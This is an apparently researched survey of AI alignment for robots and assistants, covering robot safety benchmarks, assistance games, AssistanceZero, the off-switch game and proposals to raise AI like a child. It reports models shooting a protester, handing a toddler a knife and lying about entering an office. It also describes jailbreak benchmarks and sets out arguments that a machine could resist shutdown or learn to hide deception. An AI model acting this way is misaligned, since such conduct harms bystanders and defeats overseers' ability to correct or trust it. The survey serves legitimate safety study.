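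Text can cover dangers that nobody could safely demonstrate and preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as wanting oxygen in the air. People can also read and change a constitution, which is much harder to do with the weights of a reward model. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and cultures differ, so somebody still has to decide which rules apply. They found that a short, general constitution relies on the underlying model having good intentions, while a long, detailed one held up better when that model was hostile or compromised.

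Later benchmarks test more of what a robot needs to know. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers common-sense facts, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

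Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 alongside ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark containing hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as routine ones. The company reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attacks, compared with 82% for the planning model released in July. 凤凰网 presents these figures as results on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the company did not identify the 99.5% as a result on that benchmark. In either case, the 99.5% is a result for Gemini 4 Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot's arms.

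### From answers to actions

A model that gives safe answers about robots may not act safely when it controls one. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always chose a helpful, honest and harmless response when the researchers described a situation in text. They did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in the same situation, and often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

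Better perception would not fix every failure. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not predict how often failures would happen in ordinary use. They do show that a good score on written questions, such as those in the first ASIMOV benchmark, can greatly overstate how safely a model will behave in a robot. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers at three universities similarly argue that alignment work is falling dangerously short in robots.

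Real robot arms have given similar results. For its RoboHarm benchmark, published in September 2026, the organisation Robocurve gave three models control of a pair of arms and asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports that these included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. The researchers used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Those refusals alone make up 7% of the trials, so the 97% in Downing's headline must rest on a different count.

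Some attempts are more worrying than others. A model that recognised the doll as a doll could reasonably conclude that stabbing it would hurt nobody, whereas mixing dangerous chemicals is harmful whatever the model believes. But whatever the models had learned about harm from text, it rarely led them to refuse. If the trials were divided equally among the 15 combinations of model and task, one model refused one task every time, and the other 14 combinations produced only two refusals in 280 trials.

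A robot can also do harm when its instruction is harmless. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Three other models never shot anyone.

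A rater who marked only progress towards delivering the package might count shooting the protester as progress, although hardly anyone would approve of it. The second scene is harder to judge because people disagree about when a bystander may use lethal force. A written rule may not settle it either. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human, which rules out shooting the attacker, but it also forbids the robot to stand by while the worker comes to harm.

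## A building assistant in Minecraft that must work out the goal

A robot that follows only its instruction might shoot a protester to complete a delivery, even though its user wouldn't want that. One alternative is the assistance game, in which the machine must work out what its user wants. For years researchers could solve such games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In 2025 a team at Berkeley trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which the assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan.

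### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible goals, each written θ (theta)
- a reward function R(state, human action, robot action; θ), which gives both players the same reward
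- a prior, meaning the probability of each starting state and goal before play begins
- a discount factor γ

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees the goal. The players see each other's actions, so the robot can revise its probabilities for the goals as the human acts. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because the players share that reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although neither teaching nor learning is rewarded directly.

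### Why a good worker can be a poor teacher

An example from the same paper shows why teaching can help. A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this kind of expert behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that both are worth the same and makes 50 of each.

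| Person makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but a person who takes the robot into account should do so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration, because those users will want the robot to learn quickly.

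They also tested this on a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed significantly better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. However, the teaching demonstrator was an algorithm that was given the robot's learning method, and real people may teach less well.

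People may be unable to correct a robot that does not expect them to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add a third and the robot a fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, so the odds of the wide shape double from 1:4 to 1:2. The robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. The person could not have prevented this by starting on top, since the wide shape has no block there. The robot makes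 the same mistake whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape.

A robot that expects to be taught assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would start on top, because only that move rules out the wide one. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works if the person is almost perfectly rational and can signal each goal with a different action without giving anything up. They checked this by calculation, not with people. If someone who wants the tall shape isn't trying to teach and happens to start at the side, the robot will build the wrong shape. Earlier researchers had raised similar objections, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least gives people more control over the outcome.

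### Why an unsure machine has reason to ask

Russell argues that uncertainty about the goal also gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree in the 60% of cases where she would benefit, and the average value in those cases is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

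*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, the third option is never worse than the other two, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be good or bad. A robot with this aim has no reason to disable its off switch, because such a person presses it only when the plan is bad, so a press gives the robot information about its plan that a random power cut would not.

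The result is weaker when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether a machine should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. Neth calculates how little error it can take to change the answer. The last column of the table gives the chance of a misleading answer above which Rob does better to book the hotel without asking Alice. The figure in the second row, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, is Neth's, and the figure in the first row comes from the same calculation.

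| Possible value to Alice | Book now | Ask first | Stops asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Alice's answer might mislead Rob because he mishears her, because she is lying, or because she doesn't know what she wants. Neth adds that some machines might not value information. For example, a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it.

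Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with too little confidence is ineffective because it cannot tell which plan to propose. The loss grows with the number of available actions, so it is a serious problem for an assistant with thousands of options.

### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a machine can handle a large assistance game. Their version of Minecraft is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The human and the assistant can both move, place blocks and break them. The goal is to reproduce a house that someone built for an earlier research project, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each wrong one.

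Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The most helpful version received reward only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward scheme could be dangerous, since an assistant trained with it might gain by stopping the human from building.

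AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining search with a neural network. The network takes in the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

1. the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
2. the probability of each action the human might take next
3. an estimate of the reward still to come
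4. a probability for each action the assistant could take, which directs the search towards promising ones

The search uses the predictions to simulate how the game might continue after different actions, and concentrates on the actions that lead to the most reward. During training, the network learns to predict what the search will choose. It also learns from the human's real actions and the real plan, which the training program provides.

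Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training data. In the table, the human's actions are placing or breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

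AssistanceZero did just as well when it used only the trained network and did no search during the test. But a version without memory of earlier moves was no help, which suggests that the assistant was working out the goal from what the human had done.

### Simulated humans and real ones

Training took more than 8 million steps of play, far too many for real people, so the assistant needed a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Some maximised reward. Others imitated five real people, who had built houses in 18 recorded sessions, half of which included a human assistant. The most realistic kind combined imitation with search. The table shows four of the eight. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to the actions real people took.

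| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Maximises reward with search (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates noisy rationality, was the worst at predicting real people. Assistants trained with either of the reward-maximising models also helped least when paired with other simulated humans. A poor model of the human made the assistant less useful even when the goals and the scoring rule were right.

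In the final tests, the researchers compared an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the most realistic human model to one that had learned by imitation, first from simulated builders and then from a skilled human assistant. Paired with a simulated human, the imitating assistant built about 3% of the house and saved four or five human actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved about 65 actions.

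Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

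### How much information an action carries

An assistant can find one goal among 10^400 by watching a few hundred actions, and information theory gives a rough way to check this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of 10^400 equally likely goals takes log₂(10^400), or about 1,330 bits. The game has slightly more than 20,000 actions, so a single action can carry at most about log₂(20,000), or 14.3 bits. Even at that rate, the assistant would need to see about 93 actions to identify the goal.

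Real actions carry far less information. At any moment, most of the 20,000 actions are impossible because the player cannot reach the position or there is no block there to break. Many of the rest move the player from one place to another. When ten missing blocks are within reach, which one the player places first depends mostly on habit or chance.

The information an action gives about the plan is its unpredictability to someone who has not seen the plan minus its unpredictability to someone who has. The best imitation model was given the plan and still had a prediction error of 1.9, which is about 2.7 bits if the error is in natural-logarithm units, as is normal for such software. If the same action had an unpredictability of 4 bits without the plan, it would give only about 1.3 bits about the plan. Two hundred such actions would give 260 bits, a fifth of the 1,330 bits.

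The assistant can work with less information because the goals are not equally likely. Most of the 10^400 arrangements are random heaps of blocks, but people build houses. A wall five blocks long and four high has 20 blocks. If each could be any of the ten types, independently of the others, describing the wall would take 66 bits. If the assistant knows that the player is building a solid wall of one material, it needs only 3.3 bits for the material and perhaps 3 each for the length and height. A few blocks may be enough for the assistant to infer all three, and the player can correct the height of the whole wall by breaking one block at the top.

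The assistant can also help without working out the whole plan. It can dig out the foundation as soon as the player has marked the outline, and leave the decorations to the player. It has learned most of what it needs about houses from the training data, so it only has to work out from the player's actions which of the likely houses the player is building.

### From houses to values

The experiment is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals does not by itself make an assistance game unsolvable. It is weaker evidence that a machine could learn human values this way, because the researchers had three things that nobody has for values: a defined space of possible goals (arrangements of blocks), a collection of real houses from which the assistant could learn a prior, and a scoring rule that gave the exact value of every move. The players also worked from a complete plan that never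 changed.

A similar collection for values would need complete and correct descriptions of many people's values to compare with the network's guesses during training. Researchers who could produce that would already have solved much of the problem. A missing block in Minecraft also lowers the score by only one point, wherever it belongs, while leaving out a single value could mean losing almost everything of value if Yudkowsky is right about the complexity of value.

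The prior matters most when someone wants something unusual. An assistant that has seen only intact houses might keep repairing the walls of a player who wants to build a ruin. The player can break the new blocks, and the assistant may eventually learn to leave a particular wall alone, but it has no general idea of a ruin.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and a large collection of task descriptions would supply the goals. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was complete. Unlike a chatbot trained on human ratings, the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. It would also have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. But this would still be narrow value learning, since each goal is a task that somebody has described.

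### When the machine stops deferring

Critics of assistance games argue that a machine with a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human can become confidently wrong, and will then stop deferring. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A machine can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one machine out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the machine values the risky plan at 2 or 54.

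The faulty machine prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so learning about θ doesn't help. If a person orders it to shut down, it treats the order as a mistake, because shutting down is never the best choice under its own reward function. The combination of a faulty machine and θ = 1 occurs 5% of the time and causes a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would do better not to use the machine. The proof in *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't apply here, because it requires the machine's beliefs about the reward to be sound.

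Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a difficulty that arises even without a programming error. Suppose a machine is unsure which of three goals is right and starts to pursue the first. When its operators reach for the off switch, it infers that the first goal is wrong. Letting them take over may then be better than guessing between the other two. But it could do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then pursuing the goal it settles on. A capable machine would foresee this and might resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related gap in their model, where the off switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

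The machine's resistance may do little harm if it settles on the right goal, but it is dangerous if the right goal was never among those the machine considered. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and has no further reason to listen to them.

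In a short exchange with Yudkowsky in the same article, Russell replies that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability, and that designers should start from a much weaker prior. While the machine can still learn more, it will act cautiously and ask permission. If "keep observing" might do any harm, for example by using scarce resources, it has a reason to ask about that too. Russell adds that if the machine ends up with a goal that gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they will probably still be far better off than without the machine.

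Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop asking once it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and will then act on the average of the goals that remain. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule that people currently know how to write. People would need to switch the machine off only if the rule were imperfect, and in that case the machine would not let them fix the rule.

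Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% does not answer that question, because it measures how good the result is, while designers can check only the prior and the learning rule. A goal that looks nearly right could still lead to a very bad result. A broad prior would not be enough either, because the machine also needs a model of the human to interpret what it sees, and it cannot learn that model from behaviour alone. AssistanceZero provides no evidence about whether an assistant would resist shutdown, because its assistant had no off switch.

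Carey proposes making shutdown independent of what the machine has learned. In the example, if a separate mechanism always obeys the order to shut down, the person can ask for the safe plan and switch off any machine that starts the risky one. This earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the mechanism works, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown causes other problems. If the reward is large, even a sound machine switches itself off. If the reward exactly offsets what the machine would lose, any small gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey therefore calls for a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify completely. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it,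 even when the prior and the reward function are wrong.

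## Raising a machine like a child

In an assistance game, the machine only serves the human's goals. A more ambitious idea is to let a machine grow up among people and acquire its own values, as a child does. If it came to care about the same things as the people around it, they would have less need for an off switch.

### From Turing's child machine to "model raising"

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. According to Proudfoot's *Child machines*, Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something so simple would be easy to program. He imagined teaching either a brain without a body, which would spend its time on games such as chess, or a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that could "roam the countryside". He thought the robot was the surer way to a thinking machine,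 but too slow and impractical to try.

Turing did try to educate a much simpler machine. It started with an incomplete program and tried out instructions to fill the gaps. A "pain" signal cancelled a trial instruction, and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. He had no suitable computer, so he had people work through the rules with pencil and paper. The results disappointed him because the machine learned so slowly. He also recognised that teaching takes more than rewards and punishments, since a child who could learn a poem only by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

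Later researchers built machines closer to the robot Turing had imagined. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks worked on Cog, a robot with a head, arms and cameras. Many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys. Developmental roboticists now try to teach robots to recognise faces, follow a person's gaze and point, much as infants learn to. Their goal is social intelligence, and a machine could have a lot of it without being kind.

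In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, Armstrong (2012) reports hearing some designers at a conference on artificial general intelligence propose making AI safe by raising it like a child. They wanted to start with a limited machine and teach it human values through everyday contact and feedback, before it was clever enough to fake having them.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the text that language models learn from. Developers usually teach a model most of what it knows first and train it to behave well afterwards. The paper proposes rewriting all the training text as the experience of a single "I". For example, the model would read *Moby Dick* through an account by someone reading it today. Text about forestry would become a kind grandfather's explanation, which would also teach care for the land. Aydin and colleagues hope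 that this would make the model's skills and values hard to separate, but they have not yet tested the idea.

Supporters of these proposals make three claims that are easy to confuse: a body gives a learner better evidence about people, a body gives the learner needs and therefore a basis for care, and values have to keep developing and cannot be fixed in advance. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

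### What infants learn from other people's effort

Infants start working out what others want before they can talk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 ten-month-olds cartoons in which a circle set off towards a square or a triangle and a barrier fell in its way. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a high one.

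Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the circle jumps only when the reward is greater than the effort. The square must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the triangle between 2 and 3. Counting visits would not reveal the preference for the triangle, because the circle reached each shape equally often.

The infants then saw the circle standing between the two shapes with nothing in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so Liu and colleagues measured how long the infants watched each of the circle's choices. Two more experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, to check that the infants were not just responding to the height or length of the circle's path.

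| Obstacle | Infants | Circle chooses the less valued shape | Circle chooses the more valued shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In each experiment, the infants looked longer when the circle chose the shape it had made less effort to reach. The overall difference was about 5 seconds, or 0.4 standard deviations.

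Psychologists call this reasoning the naive utility calculus. The observer assumes that people choose the action with the greatest reward minus cost, and infers what they want from their actions. This is very close to IRL. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that makes this inference, and it accounted for their results and several earlier ones better than simpler models did. The inference therefore doesn't require a body if somebody supplies the assumptions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with these assumptions or learn them from their own movements and from watching others.

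Other experiments had similar results. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a hard route to a goal than when it took an easy one. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) reports that one-year-olds also consider the danger an agent accepts.

However, studies of infants are often small. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reviews a decade of large joint projects and concludes that only some of the findings replicate well. One doubtful finding is that infants prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated a famous experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, as expected by chance. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference by measuring where infants looked, but lists several other failed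 replications. The evidence that infants work out what others want is currently stronger than the evidence that they prefer those who help.

Slightly older children sometimes help even when they have to give something up. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), a stranger dropped pieces of fruit where 19-month-olds could reach them but he could not, and stretched out his arm for them. For a control group, he threw the fruit there on purpose and only looked at it. In the first group, 14 of 24 infants gave him some fruit, compared with 1 of 24 in the control group. The researchers then tested other infants just before a meal, when they had gone an average of 2.2 hours without food instead of 1.3. Of these infants, 9 of 24 gave the stranger fruit when he reached for it, and none of the 24 in the control group did.

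The stranger never asked for the fruit or thanked anyone, and 10 of the 23 infants who gave him some handed over every piece. But more than half of the infants he reached towards gave him nothing. Infants with siblings gave more often, as did those from cultures that emphasise connection to others, and these two factors explained about 10% of the variation. The kitchen game tested for a similar cultural difference in adults. Barragan and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small and they had no data on family income. The experiment shows that some toddlers act on another person's need, but it does not establish how much of this comes from their upbringing.

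### Better evidence and the wrong goal

The best-supported claim for giving a machine a body is that it supplies better evidence. A person who pushes a robot arm or builds a house with an assistant gives the machine information that a written description would probably leave out. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that a machine also learns more when it acts, because it can look for the information it needs and see what its actions cause. They cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten moved a carousel while another rode in it. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision.

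*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between animals and current robots. Animals first learn how the world works by acting in it, and humans later attach language to that knowledge. Many robot models instead start with language and add action later. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that training through social interaction might help future systems share human norms.

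These arguments are about learning how the world works and what people want, but they do not show that the learner will use this knowledge for people's benefit. Paolo and colleagues give an example of this problem. They consider the systems that choose social media posts closer to embodiment than language models, because these systems learn from people's reactions and try things out to see what each person likes. They think this makes such systems easier to align, but warn that they can also encourage addiction. A system rewarded for holding people's attention gets better at it as it learns more about them, whether or not they benefit.

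Paolo and colleagues expect developers to align embodied machines mainly by setting the machines' goals, which they compare to bringing up children or training pets. They consider this easier than editing huge amounts of training data, though they accept that the machines would still need oversight. But researchers turned to value learning because they did not know how to set the right goal.

### Needs as a basis for care

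A stronger claim is that having a body would give a machine a reason to care about others. In the most optimistic version of this argument, general intelligence requires a body, and embodied beings have to coordinate, live together and share resources. Human morality supposedly rests on the same foundations, so the values of embodied AIs would vary no more than those of people do. Even if this were true, it would not be very reassuring, because some people are cruel. Having a body also doesn't always lead to a social life, since octopuses are intelligent but most live alone.

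In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose a machine that can suffer damage and can "die", meaning it reaches a state in which none of its actions makes any difference. To survive for long, it needs to keep its options open. They measure this as *empowerment*, roughly how much influence its actions have over what happens next. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has a reason to keep its partners healthy. Over time, it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

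The last step is the hardest to justify. A farmer who buys a tractor loses the practical reason to keep a plough ox healthy, and a machine that no longer needed people would likewise lose its practical reason to help them. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that when agents depend on one another enough, cooperation leaves more options open than domination does. They also expect mortal machines to be wary of irreversible actions. They acknowledge that a machine that wants to survive might resist being shut down, but think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

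They report no experiments of their own. The most relevant experiment they cite is from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, in which Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, each with either high or low energy. Only one has food, and at each step it can either eat or feed its partner. At each step without food, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it gets food. The agent with the food learns to reduce its "drive", a measure of discomfort that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent.

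| Observes the partner's energy | Adds half the partner's drive to its own | Learns to share |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, more often when the partner is hungry |

A short calculation shows why observing the partner was not enough. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent gives the food away, there is a 10% chance that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an average increase of 0.29. If only its own drive counts, it gains nothing in return, even when it can see that its partner is hungry. If half the partner's drive counts too, feeding the partner reduces the total by 1.47, which far outweighs the average increase. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 on the partner's drive would be enough to favor sharing.

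The agent therefore shared because Yoshida and Man added its partner's drive to the agent's own. Having needs of its own and knowing its partner's needs had not been enough to make it share, which illustrates the difference between understanding a value and adopting it.

In another simulation, both agents could move around and find food, but hunger or an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Even then, they did not learn to help each other unless the researchers linked their drives. The agents were too short-sighted for this result to be a fair test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' mechanism, which it seems to contradict. While both could move, an agent had an accident on average once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away is worth almost nothing. A more far-sighted agent might have found it worthwhile to keep its partner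 alive.

Yoshida and Man also tested agents that could not see each other's energy directly. Each agent had an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to infer its own energy from its expression, then used the same rule to infer its partner's. In a small world where it had to carry food to its partner, pairs with linked drives survived for more than 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 for pairs in which the agent could only observe. This worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, so a robot built differently from a person cannot learn to read human faces by studying itself.

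Differences between bodies also affect what there is to value. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that some human values belong to the body. For example, a person's body keeps its temperature steady and fights infection without the person choosing to. A machine that learned only from people's choices could miss values like these. Giving it a body might not help, because a robot has different needs, such as electricity and spare parts.

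### What a child brings to its upbringing

Perhaps the most serious objection to raising a machine like a child is that children are not blank notebooks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A child responds well to kindness because of how human brains work, and a machine with a different design could respond differently. They point out that the Soviet Union tried and failed to use education to turn people into the perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", so they see little reason to expect education alone to give a machine a human nature.

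A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that small differences in the brain can produce a psychopath, whom a normal upbringing cannot reliably teach to share other people's values. Another adds that a monkey, a dog or a fish would not become a person if raised like one. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in navigation, where some of the brain circuits that animals use to find their way are active before the animal has explored anything, and experience then adjusts them to the real world. If moral development works the same way, upbringing adjusts innate structure that a machine may not have.

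Good behaviour during the upbringing would not settle the matter. Armstrong lists four things that people might be producing when they train a well-behaved young AI:

- an AI that is friendly
- an AI that has learned to lie and hide things
- an AI that will behave completely differently once it leaves the training environment
- an AI that has the wrong idea of what counts as "human" or "suffering", because nobody thought to teach it something so obvious

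A developer of OpenCog, an AI system whose designers favoured this approach, replied that the team's confidence came from knowing how the system worked, not from comparing it to a child. OpenCog stores its goals explicitly, along with estimates of how likely each action is to achieve them. The team could check these while the system was young and simple, then watch for signs of deception as it matured. The developer admitted that a complex system would be hard to read and that the team had no time to work out the argument formally. Another commenter answered that reading the code might expose a lying AI, but would not show how it would act in new situations or what its concepts left out.

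Aydin and colleagues suggest instead that a model might absorb values from well-chosen text, just as children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules they follow. They are not concerned about whether the result is a real person or just a stable imitation of one, because they think either could provide a foundation for values. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk.

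In practice, a stable imitation might be good enough if it held up in situations unlike the training. The failures of Claude models in tests with a simulated robot give reason to doubt that it would. But developers did not raise those models the way Aydin and colleagues propose, so the tests do not show whether the proposal would work.

### Values that keep developing

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that values must keep developing after the upbringing because any fixed description of them will eventually fail, whether people write it or a machine learns it. Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose, and some values may conflict in ways that no common scale can resolve. A powerful AI also changes the world in which people formed their values.

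Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get its user's consent before doing anything important. At first, asking for approval is enough. But if the user grows attached to the assistant, they may start approving things they would otherwise have refused. The rule then no longer protects the user, even though the assistant still follows it. Collecting more approvals would not reveal the problem, because the user's approval has become unreliable.

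In Spizzirri's account, the trouble begins when a system becomes "closed", meaning that neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret values can change in response to what happens. Retraining it every month only replaces an old snapshot with a newer one. The machine in an assistance game is also closed, because even if it is unsure which reward function is right, it cannot question whether a reward function is the right way to describe human values.

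An "open" system would keep learning from people, face the real consequences of its actions, take part in moral discussion and revise its own concepts. Spizzirri thinks it would probably have to develop among many agents, because a single supervisor would give it too narrow a moral education. The proposal is for highly autonomous systems. For a limited tool under human supervision, a fixed set of values is often enough.

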